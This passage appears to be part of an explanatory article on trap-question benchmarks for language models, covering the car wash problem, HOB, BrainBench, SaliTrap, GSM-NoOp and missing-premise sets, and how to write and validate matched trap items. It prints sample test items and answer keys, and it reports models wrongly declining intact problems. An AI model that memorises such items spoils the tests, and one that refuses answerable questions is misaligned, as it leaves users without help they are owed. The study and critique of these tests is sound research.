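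GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly, but the requirement didn't affect it much more than the others. The requirement lowered its score by 2.5 points on average, compared with 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B. But GPT-OSS-120B barely preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to produce "drive". If it had started from Qwen3.5-27B's score of +6.1, the same shift would have left it at +3.6, still in favour of walking. In Opper's test, where it had to give a reason, it chose to drive in only one of ten runs.

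The evidence is stronger for the other six models than for GPT-OSS-120B. Those six preferred walking at short distances, which a careful reasoner would never do. GPT-OSS-120B's curve slopes but stays below zero, which doesn't prove that the model overlooked the car. A careful reasoner's preference for driving could also grow with distance, because there are two reasons to drive at 5 km and only one at 50 metres.

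Li and colleagues describe the shift as roughly constant and report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves. But any two curves that fall over the same range tend to correlate strongly, and the shift varies a lot. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 4.9 points but was 8.8 at 10 metres. The coffee question is also an imperfect control because it changes both the errand and the destination. Asking about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card would be a closer match.

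Li and colleagues found similar curves for questions about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. The tyre question is a poor trap item because its official answer is to drive there on the flat tyre, which they use elsewhere in the paper as an example of a plan that doesn't work.

With other requirements, the shift was often large enough to give the right answer throughout. In one test, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the person needed. Five of the six models preferred the suitable shop at every price difference, although their scores still varied with the price. A model can therefore answer correctly across the range tested without treating the requirement as decisive.

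### Which requirements models miss

Li and colleagues wrote the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to measure how widespread the problem is. They classified the prompts by the heuristic that can mislead the model and by the requirement that the heuristic leaves out. The four heuristics are choosing the nearest option, the quickest, the cheapest, or the one that sounds related to the goal, such as a petrol station for a tyre repair.

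Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times in their own words. Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the fourteen, graded the answers. The main results come from 142 questions in which an unstated requirement holds:

| Kind of requirement | Example of a plan that fails | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window matters | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% |
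| Scope: the place must offer the service | Having a tyre repaired at a petrol station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the means must be able to do the job | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: a precondition must hold | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

Questions about presence were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Judging by the published percentages, only 18 of the 142 questions are about presence, so this weakness has little effect on the overall average of 84.2%, and a tester who reports only a single score would miss it.

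These are the results for nine of the models. The last column covers 141 rewritten questions in which the requirement no longer holds:

| Model | All 142 questions | Presence only | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.3% | 78.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.9% | 91.1% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.0% | 57.8% | 77.2% |
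| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.0% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.0% | 60.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.8% | 29.4% | 51.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.6% | 31.7% | 87.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 answered Opper's question correctly all ten times but missed about a fifth of HOB's presence questions. Passing the famous question is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle similar ones.

The immediate preferences that Li and colleagues measured were also a poor guide to accuracy on the presence questions. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash in every wording but solved only 31.7% of the presence questions, while Qwen3.5-27B preferred walking in every wording and solved 78.3%. The two tests use different questions, and in HOB the models could write before answering, which may have helped Qwen3.5-27B more.

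In one of the rewritten questions, you go to the car wash to pick up a gift card, so you can walk. A model that still recommends driving shows *over-application*, or acting on a requirement where it does not hold. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on the rewritten questions than on the originals, so some of their correct answers to the originals may have come from a general preference for the more cautious option. GPT-OSS-120B did better on the rewritten questions, so over-application was not its main problem.

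The comparison is imprecise because the rewriting often changed much more than the deciding fact, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of closely matched pairs, to fix this.

HOB also includes 19 scenarios, each with three strengths of temptation. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest temptation to 76.1% and then 84.3% with the weakest, as expected from the distance curves. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the car wash is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away, but all three versions leave out the sentence about wanting to wash the car. Without it, "walk" is a sensible answer at 50 metres, and most people would drive two miles whatever the errand. If the other scenarios also leave out the goal, the result is weak evidence about how models handle unstated requirements.

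### BrainBench

Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, sorts 100 questions into 20 categories of five. HOB separates what tempts the model from what it overlooks, but BrainBench puts every kind of trap in a single list. Some of its categories concern unstated requirements, while others involve wordplay, nested negations or exponential growth. These are five of them, with the average score of the eight model configurations that Tang tested:

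| Category | What goes wrong | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | The model forgets that an object must be present | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | The model suggests observing something from a place where it can't be seen | 40.0% |
| Broken device | The model recommends the device that isn't working | 60.8% |
| Temporal impossibility | The model recommends something that it is too late to do | 78.3% |
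| Exponential growth | The model underestimates repeated doubling | 95.0% |

The first category contains questions like the car wash one. In one example, you have to return a rental car to an agency across the street and must choose whether to walk or drive. This category and HOB's presence questions are the hardest parts of their respective sets, so the weakness is less likely to come from the wording of one set. The growth questions are easy, which fits the earlier evidence that strong models have largely mastered the lily-pad puzzle.

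Overall scores ranged from 39.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% without reasoning mode and 74.0% with it. The two GPT-4o models are much older than the others and got every question in the first category wrong. Leaving them out raises that category's average from 40% to about 53%.

Differences within a category are too small to interpret. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals are out of 300 answers for 100 questions, which implies three runs per question. If so, each category score is based on only 15 answers. Reasoning mode lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the first category by 6.7 points, or one answer, and raised GPT-5.4's by 13.3 points, or two answers.

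Tang calls the questions "trivially easy for humans" but did not test any people, and that claim needs checking in light of the car wash survey. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when your boat needs repairs. The official answer is to sail, because the boat must be at the dock, but a boat in need of repair may not be fit to sail.

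### SaliTrap

In the car wash question, the model only has to choose the workable option. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 items in which the user asks for help with a plan that can't work. The model should point this out instead of carrying on with the plan. Each item includes numbers, six on average, that could prompt a calculation.

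The researchers group the items by why the plan fails. The table shows how often the two best models responded correctly:

| Dimension | Example | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Carrying sand in an open funnel | 30.3% | 52.8% |
| Environmental mismatch | Navigating by compass in a strong magnetic field | 45.7% | 39.0% |
| Temporal or physiological violation | Studying tomorrow to raise the mark of a past exam | 62.5% | 42.9% |
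| Rule mismatch | Paying in a supermarket with amusement park tokens | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| All items | | 54.8% | 45.5% |

Eight of the twelve models scored below 30% overall, and the lowest, MiniMax-M2.7, scored 8.8%. Wu and colleagues say missing prerequisites are consistently the hardest to notice, but GPT-5.5 did best on them. A model's weaknesses may depend more on the model than on the dimension.

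SaliTrap overlaps only partly with HOB. The funnel would count as a capability problem in HOB, and the tokens resemble HOB's scope questions. SaliTrap has no equivalent of HOB's presence questions, because its users have no workable option to choose. It tests whether a model will challenge the user's plan, while HOB tests whether a model can pick a better one.

The low scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Wu and colleagues kept items that at least one of four strong models had failed and rewrote items that were too easy. Those four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the twelve they scored. They say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. They also kept up to five versions of each scenario, so the 1,145 items may represent as few as 229 different situations.

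The marking is also strict. A model fails if it notices the problem but still helps with the plan, as GLM-5.1 did in 44.0% of its answers. That seems fair for the funnel, because a schedule for carrying sand in it is useless. It is less clearly fair for the tokens. The shopper has 280 yuan of goods and a 30 yuan discount, and asks for the total and the change to expect. The best answer is probably that the goods cost 250 yuan but the supermarket won't accept the tokens. A grader might fail that answer for going along with the plan, even though the price is right however the shopper pays. Wu and colleagues' own rules exclude items with an ordinary sub-question like this one.

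## Word problems with irrelevant, missing or impossible information

SaliTrap's questions contain numbers that can prompt a model to start calculating. School word problems encourage the same reflex through two heuristics: use every number, and assume that the problem has an answer. Both usually work because textbooks rarely include irrelevant numbers or unanswerable questions.

### The captain's age

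In 1841 Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a long description of a ship and its voyage, then asked her for the captain's age. A mathematics-education group in Grenoble later gave a shorter version to 97 pupils aged about seven to nine, telling them that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a boat and asking how old the captain was. According to *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* (1980), 76 of the pupils worked out an age from the two numbers. The lure answer is 36, the sum of the two. Asking how many animals are on the boat would make a good matched control, because adding is then correct.

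The group then tried six similar problems in 13 classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them. Of 171 younger pupils, 127 gave an age without expressing doubt. Older pupils did better, though the article gives both 23 out of 118 and "about a third" as the number who gave an age. The larger figure may include pupils who answered but said the problem was odd.

The pupils gave some thought to their calculations. One, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, rejected 130 and 120 as too old and settled on 125 ÷ 5 = 25. The pupil sensibly checked whether the answer was plausible, but not whether the question could be answered. Another child gave his own age as 20 after reading a problem about coloured pencils. When the teacher pointed out that he knew he wasn't 20, he said it was the teacher's fault for giving him the wrong numbers.

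In one class of 28, nine pupils said they couldn't find the age of a captain who had 36 sheep and lost 10 overboard. The same nine then answered that a teacher with seven rows of four tables in her classroom was 28. Since 36 − 10 = 26 is also a believable age, the difference probably comes from the story. A teacher is more closely connected to her classroom than a captain is to sheep, so the second problem looks more normal. The order may also have mattered, because by the second problem the pupils may have felt that they ought to answer something.

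In 2018 the question about the sheep, the goats and the captain's age appeared in an exam for fifth-graders in Sichuan. The journalist Wu reports in *26 sheep + 10 goats = a lot of flak* that the education authorities defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil wrote that the captain should be at least 18. A good answer can include a minimum age like this, as long as it makes clear that the captain's age can't be worked out from the number of animals.

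### Numbers that the solution doesn't need

The captain's-age problem triggers both heuristics at once. A tester can isolate the first by adding an irrelevant number to a solvable problem. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The resulting dataset is called GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context".

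In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. Just before the question, the researchers inserted a sentence about how far her neighbour rides to the bus station every day. They built such sentences from templates and varied three things:

- whether the sentence was on the same topic as the problem;
- whether it mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem;
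- whether its number was similar in size to the others.

This produced 58,052 questions. In their printed version of Jeanne's problem, the neighbour rides 8 kilometres, which is also the right answer. A model misled into answering with the neighbour's number would be marked correct, so the added number should never equal the answer.

The models in the study, Codex and GPT-3.5, are long obsolete. For at most 18% of the original problems they could solve, they also solved every altered version. This measure is strict because a single mistake on any version counts against the problem. A model with a 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions would solve all 20 only 36% of the time, if its errors were independent. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question, at least one was right in up to 99.7% of cases, so the models could usually find the solution. Telling the models they could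 ignore irrelevant information also helped.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. For a further set, GSM-NoOp (short for "no operation"), they added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't change the calculation.

In one well-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The matched control would be a version in which Oliver gives five away, which makes 185 correct.

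Scores fell for all the models. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, over 65%, and GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, before the question didn't generally restore their scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models can't reason logically and instead copy the steps of solutions in their training data.

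### Problems with the statistics

*GSM-Symbolic* bases part of its argument on a different and much smaller drop in accuracy, on problems where only the names and numbers change. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better.

The new versions also tend to use larger numbers, which makes arithmetic slips more likely. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, a child has 62 toys in the original problem and between 100 and 500 in the new versions. For one small model, an ICLR blog post estimated that the larger numbers alone would lower the score on that template by 4.5 points. The model's actual drop across all the templates was 5.9 points.

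Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with openly available weights, using a method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as independent. Eight models showed a significant change, and the larger numbers accounted for about half of those cases.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. ICLR Blogposts found weak evidence of a general decline across the models taken together, but a decline this small and uncertain can't support a broad claim that models don't reason.

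The NoOp drops are a different matter. They are far too large to be chance, and ICLR Blogposts found them significant for every model.

### Is the extra clause really irrelevant?

A drop in scores on the NoOp problems is evidence of a trap failure only if the added clause doesn't change the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checks this in a 2026 retest of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the NoOp problems, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses. On the full set, scores fell by about as much as in the original study.

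The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 which of the clauses were truly irrelevant, and it judged that only 117 were. On problems with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

Some of the rejected clauses were plainly faulty. In one basketball problem, the added clause says officials reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This could change his total, so a model that takes it into account is reading carefully.

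Other rejections are harder to justify. GPT-5.5 discarded a clause about an item's price last month and another about how much a bag held last season, though a careful reader would ignore both and use the current figures. Yet GPT-5.5 kept a similar clause about days off in an earlier month. The filter probably removed some good trap items. It may also have favoured easy items, because a clause that misleads one model is likely to look ambiguous to another. Opus 4.6 also screened the clauses, and its choices often differed from GPT-5.5's. It kept 36% of the clauses, but the drops on its selection were also too small to distinguish from zero. It would be better for people to decide which clauses to keep before seeing any model's results.

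The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also showed no clear drop on the filtered problems. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the choice of problems rather than from newer models, and faulty clauses may have caused much of the drop in 2024 as well.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, largely avoid having to judge whether each clause is relevant. They generate artificial problems from a diagram of how the quantities depend on each other, then add quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. These additions still significantly affected both the steps the models chose and their arithmetic. So irrelevant information could still mislead the models of early 2025, even if the NoOp results exaggerate how often this happens.

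A good answer to the kiwi problem is 190, perhaps with a note that this includes the small ones. A model that refuses to answer fails, because the problem has a solution. Problems with irrelevant information are therefore a useful complement to the next kind, in which refusing can be correct.

### Missing information

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and checked by hand that the problems no longer had a solution. In one of the original problems, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. Without the sprint length, we know only that he runs nine times that length each week. A good answer would include this and a question about how long a sprint is. An answer of 540 would suggest that the model had memorised the original problem.

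The table shows how often some of the models noticed that a fact was missing and either declined to answer or asked for it. It also shows how often they wrongly declined the intact problems, and how many tokens they wrote in each case.

| Model | Reasoning mode | Declined, fact missing | Declined, intact | Tokens, fact missing | Tokens, intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 55.7% | 0.3% | 838 | 348 |
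| Gemini 1.5 | No | 54.5% | 0.5% | 103 | 156 |
| GPT-4o | No | 46.9% | 0.5% | 202 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 44.0% | 0.5% | 219 | 246 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 40.0% | 1.2% | 762 | 449 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 23.7% | 1.4% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

The models with a reasoning mode wrote far more when a fact was missing, and most of them noticed the gap less often than the models without one. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack critical thinking. However, o1 did best, so a long chain of thought doesn't necessarily prevent a model from noticing the gap. The study also compares different models, all now old.

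DeepSeek R1 often seems to have detected the flaw in a question and continued anyway. In 95.5% of its responses, it expressed doubt about whether the question had an answer, on average by the second paragraph. It still wrote about 54 paragraphs, compared with 21 for an intact problem, and declined to answer only 16.5% of the time. The 95.5% would be more informative alongside the same figure for intact problems, since a model that writes this much may express doubt about almost anything.

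The marking also fails any numerical answer, even one that states a sensible assumption. For example, a model fails if it answers 900 metres and states that it assumed 100-metre sprints, although the user can see the assumption and correct it.

The test needs intact problems as well as altered ones, because a model that refused every question would score 100% on the altered ones. Subtracting the second percentage in the table from the first corrects for this. The difference is 55.4 points for o1 and 16.3 for R1, and would be zero for a model that always refused. On 58 harder competition mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 2 27B noticed a missing fact most often, 38.5% of the time, but it also declined 11.5% of the intact versions.

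Two of the study's other sets have no intact versions, so a model that always refused would get a perfect score on them. One contains 300 problems whose questions the researchers swapped. For example, a story about Paco's cookies ends with the question of how many pencils "she" has. R1 declined 84.3% of these, far more than when a single number was missing. As with the captain and the teacher, a question that has nothing to do with the story is easier to reject than one that seems to fit.

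### Contradictions and redefined terms

A problem can also have all the facts it needs but no solution, because its conditions contradict each other. Models did badly on the unsolvable problems in RoR-Bench. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) included some contradictions in a set of 30 questions about logic and digital circuits. They gave each question once to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

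One question defines F as "not F, or A", where each letter is either true or false. If A is true, F must be true. If A is false, F would have to equal its own opposite, which is impossible. Claude and GPT gave this answer, but Gemini said that F is always true. A good answer identifies the conflict and any case in which the problem has a solution.

The set mainly covers familiar symbols and words that are given new meanings. In ordinary logic notation, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt redefines AB as A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. Under the usual rules, this simplifies to B, the lure answer. Under the new definition, it means "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true. Claude followed the new definition, but GPT and Gemini answered B. The matched control is the same expression without the redefinition.

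Thota and colleagues describe this kind of redefinition in one place as "AB is defined as A+B", but their table of failures gives only "AB = A + B". A model could read the second version as an ordinary equation that holds only when A and B are equal, which would make B a correct answer.

Another prompt describes a NAND gate, a circuit component, as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. A real NAND gate gives a 0 in that case and a 1 in every other. Claude rejected the description and used the standard meaning. This resembles the competition problems in which models override a stated condition, but it may also be a reasonable correction if the prompt reads like a mistaken claim about real gates. Starting the prompt with "For this question only" would remove the doubt. The correct answer would then follow the new definition, and could note that it is unusual.

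Claude and GPT scored 90% on the full set and Gemini scored 80%. The percentages imply that only seven questions involved a redefinition, of which Claude and GPT got six right and Gemini five. Six out of seven is compatible with a true success rate from about 49% to 97%, so the difference between the models could easily be chance. Ignoring a redefinition, which Thota and colleagues call the most common type of failure, accounts for four wrong answers across all three models.

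The scores are uncertain too. Gemini's 80% implies six wrong answers, but the table of failures lists eight. All three models failed two of those eight questions because they assumed a standard convention about a circuit without saying so, as many engineers would. A set this small can show that a strong model sometimes ignores a new definition. Measuring how often would require many more redefinitions, several runs of each, and the same questions with the usual meanings.

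## Writing and validating a set of trap items

Many of the test sets described so far contain questions with a wrong official answer, a second sensible reading or a control that differs from the trap question in too many ways. A tester can catch most of these faults before testing any model. Li and colleagues tried this with CORE-100, the set of closely matched pairs they built after HOB.

### Naming the heuristic and the lure answer

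The first step is to write down the heuristic, the lure answer and the fact that makes the lure wrong. For example, someone may want to copy a key at a shop across the road when the key is somewhere else. People usually skip a detour when the shop is that close, so the lure answer is to go straight there. This is wrong because the shop needs the original key.

The lure has to be a good answer in some similar situation, or the item can't have a matched control. Li and colleagues dropped a scenario in which the lure was to release new software without testing it. People reject that option whatever the circumstances, so no edit to the scenario could make it the right answer.

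The requirement also has to be certain and widely known. A scenario about watch batteries failed because many jewellery shops replace them, and one about pool chlorine failed because household bleach works too. Another depended on a post office's appointment rules for passports, which are not common knowledge. A model that gets such a question wrong may lack a fact or know of an exception.

### Writing the trap item

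Here is a first draft of the key question:

> I need a copy of my front door key. The hardware shop is across the road, and my flatmate, who has a key, works ten minutes away in the other direction. Should I go straight to the shop or see her first?

The intended answer is to see the flatmate first. The question makes the detour unattractive and leaves out the fact that the shop needs the original key.

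### Editing it into a matched control

Changing "a copy of" to "a hook for" turns the key question into its matched control. A shop can sell you a hook without seeing the key, so going straight there is now the right answer.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended edits like this for language tests in general. In one example, a sentence says that an astronaut's career followed the normal path *once* NASA picked her, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events. A contrast set is a question together with several such edits, and a model passes only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues want the people who designed the test to write the edits, because they know best what it should measure. For many of the tests they tried, a set of around 1,000 questions took about a week of one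 person's work. They warn that although a contrast set can reveal a failure, passing it doesn't confirm an ability, since there are always other edits to try.

In one CORE-100 scenario, the edit changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same, but the action that people prefer is reversed. Li and colleagues allowed a difference of at most two words between the versions, and required a score of at least 0.80 on a measure of how many characters they share. They then applied the same standard to 100 of HOB's rewritten questions:

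| | CORE-100 | HOB |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in length | 0.25 words | 10.2 words |
| Pairs within two words of each other | 100% | 13% |
| Pairs with enough shared characters | 100% | 7% |
| Pairs that meet both criteria | 100% | 4% |

CORE-100's perfect score is expected because Li and colleagues built it to meet these criteria. The HOB column shows what happens without them. For example, the original version of HOB's gift-card question is about washing a car before a road trip tomorrow. The rewrite drops the road trip and the deadline and adds a friend's birthday. If a model changes its answer, any of these differences could be the reason.

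### Adding three more versions

Two more versions of the trap item each add a sentence. One sentence states the requirement, and the other is irrelevant but has the same length, structure and position. For the couch, the additions are "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and "the couch has a light gray fabric cover". A model that answers correctly only with the first sentence probably overlooked the requirement in the original item. If the irrelevant sentence helps just as much, stating the requirement didn't cause the improvement.

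The added sentence must not give the answer or change the question. HOB's explicit version of the car wash question asks how to get the car there instead of whether to walk or drive.

The last version is the context-shifted item. CORE-100 has none, but traps based on famous puzzles need them, as the example of the chameleons and football fans showed. The key question isn't based on a famous puzzle, but changing its story can still show whether a model's answer depends on something specific to keys and hardware shops.

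| Version of the key question | Change | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control | "a copy of" becomes "a hook for" | Go straight to the shop |
| Requirement stated | Adds "The shop needs the original key to cut a copy." | See the flatmate first |
| Irrelevant sentence | Adds "The shop needs a new sign to attract more customers." | See the flatmate first |
| Context-shifted | "Grandad's watch needs engraving by Sunday. It's in a drawer at Mum's, a bus ride away, and the jeweller is right downstairs. Where do I start, at the jeweller's or at Mum's?" | Start at Mum's |

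The context-shifted item needs a control of its own. Replacing "engraving" with "a gift box" would do.

### Having people check every version

For CORE-100, five people judged each version of each scenario. Nobody saw two versions of the same scenario, because comparing them would have revealed what was being tested. The raters chose an action or answered "both", "depends" or "neither", and scored their confidence and how natural the text sounded from 1 to 5. Two auditors then read each trap item beside its control and judged whether only the intended fact had changed.

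A scenario passed if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action, no more than one abstained, average confidence was at least 3.5, average naturalness was at least 3, and both auditors approved the pair.

Of the 141 candidate items, 100 passed, 17 failed in the last round, and Li and colleagues excluded the other 24. Fifteen of those 24 had failed again after the one rewrite that the rules allowed. Judging by the reference numbers, one of the 15 appears to have been a version of HOB's own car wash question.

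The first draft of the key question would probably fail too. Suppose three of the five raters choose to see the flatmate and two go straight to the shop, explaining that most people carry a key to their own front door, so the writer could copy that one. This reading is sensible, like the one in which the car is already at the car wash. The repair is to change "who has a key" to "who has my only key" in every version that contains the phrase. New raters should then judge all the versions again, because a repair to one can spoil another. CORE-100's raters came from the same small pool in every round, so some saw repaired versions of scenarios they already knew. Asking raters for their reasons also helps, since you can't tell from a three-to-two vote what went wrong.

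Agreement by four out of five is a fairly coarse filter. A question still has about a 53% chance of passing if only 70% of people would choose the intended answer.

Li and colleagues had originally required an average naturalness of 4. The trap items averaged 3.96 in the first round, and the rule would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They lowered the floor to 3 using only the ratings and recorded the change. That is much better than adjusting a rule after seeing how models score, but it left the set with controls that sound less natural than the trap items. The controls averaged between 3.3 and 3.6 in the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the trap items, so a model might respond differently to a control partly because it sounds odd. Trying the scale on ordinary questions first would have shown what floor was realistic.

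When arithmetic or logic settles a trap's answer, raters should check that the question has only one reading and that the official solution is sound, rather than vote on the answer. Most people say the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, so a four-of-five rule would reject the question or, worse, approve the lure answer.

Testers who generate items from templates sometimes have people check only a sample. For *BLiMP* (2019), a large set of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, 20 people judged five pairs of each of 67 types. The majority agreed with the official label 96.4% of the time, and two further types failed the check. Sampling works when items of one type share the same faults. A faulty type can then stand out clearly. In *CxMP* (2026), another set of language pairs, at least two of three raters chose the official answer for 96.7% of all items, but for only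 67.9% of items about phrases like "kicked at the ball", where the kick may miss. Hand-written scenarios can each go wrong in their own way, so people need to read all of them.

Using a language model instead of human raters can let bad labels through. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested this on pairs from BLiMP and a similar set in Quebec French. Some of the BLiMP labels didn't have majority support among human judges. A single person caught 47% of these, but models that chose the better sentence caught only 9% to 20%. For example, people split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", and none of the model-based checks flagged the pair.

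The models also rejected good pairs, and these tended to be the harder ones. Tang and Qu's main filter used Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each sentence separately. Among the pairs that people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter rejected than on those it accepted. Removing everything it rejected raised the ten models' average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. These pairs test grammar, but the risk of discarding good items should be at least as great with traps, because a model that falls for a trap will mark the official answer wrong.

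### Freezing the set

Before testing any model, the tester finalizes the questions, official answers, lures and scoring rules. To be able to prove later that these haven't changed, the tester can save them in a file and publish the file's cryptographic hash on a dated page. The hash is a short code calculated from the file. It doesn't reveal the questions, but changing even one character of the file produces a different code.

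Li and colleagues fixed the inclusion rule for CORE-100 before running any models. They froze the scenarios in batches of 54, 28 and 18, and recorded a hash for each batch before running any model on it. With this approach, results on an early batch can still influence the writing of a later one, which freezing all the scenarios at once would prevent.

Freezing the items also preserves any mistakes in them. In 150 of the 200 CORE-100 prompts with an added clause, the clause follows a full stop but begins with a lower-case letter. The error occurs in both kinds of added clause, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them.

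### How many items a set needs

If a model answers a share p of N independent questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N).

If a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 6 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula breaks down on small sets. A model that gets five out of five would have a margin of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests and found that even with 100 questions, intervals from this formula contained the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which stays sensible for small sets:

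| Correct answers | Wilson 95% interval | Effect of one item on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% | 20 points |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% | 10 points |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 5 points |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 1 point |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.25 points |

Each BrainBench category has five questions, so replacing one can change the category's score by 20 points. Tang found three questions that all eight model configurations failed on every run and ten that they all solved on every run. The category about actions that defeat their own purpose contains questions of both kinds.

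These calculations assume independent questions, so the five versions of the key question count as one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses GSM-Symbolic templates to measure the effect of reusing scenarios. One small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates, ten from each, which gives a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points.

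Under the standard formula, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for this model. For ten variants the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so 100 such problems provide about as much information as 13 independent ones.

Repeated runs of the same question don't count as new questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites evidence that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same item. A tester collecting 1,000 answers usually learns more about a type of trap by running 200 scenarios five times each than by running 20 scenarios 50 times each.

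### Keeping only the items that models fail

Suppose two equally good models each fail 60 of 200 candidate questions, with no tendency to fail the same ones. If a tester keeps only the 60 that the first model failed, that selection alone will make the first model score 0% and the other about 70%.

Unpuzzles and SaliTrap used softer versions of this filter, and BrainBench chose its categories partly from published collections of model failures. Such sets can illustrate a type of failure but can't show how common it is. The environmental-science traps went through the opposite filter, which favours the strongest models.

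Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the edits without consulting a model, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's quirks. They accept testing a few early items on a model to see which kinds of question are worth the effort. The final set should include every item that passes human validation, whether or not models answer it correctly. If the tester has to filter items by model performance, they can report how many candidates were removed and exclude the models used for filtering from the results.

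CORE-100 mostly follows this advice. Human ratings alone decided which scenarios stayed, although Claude drafted the texts and two Claude models were among those tested. Requiring people to agree also keeps the questions that people find easy, so a fair human score needs raters who had no part in choosing the items.

### When the questions become public

A published trap loses value as models train on it and on discussions of it. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which this kind of information can reach a model:

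- Its training text contains the questions.
- Its training text contains the material that the questions come from.
- The question asks for a prediction, but the outcome is already in the training text.
- The questions are new, but the training text is full of others with the same pattern.
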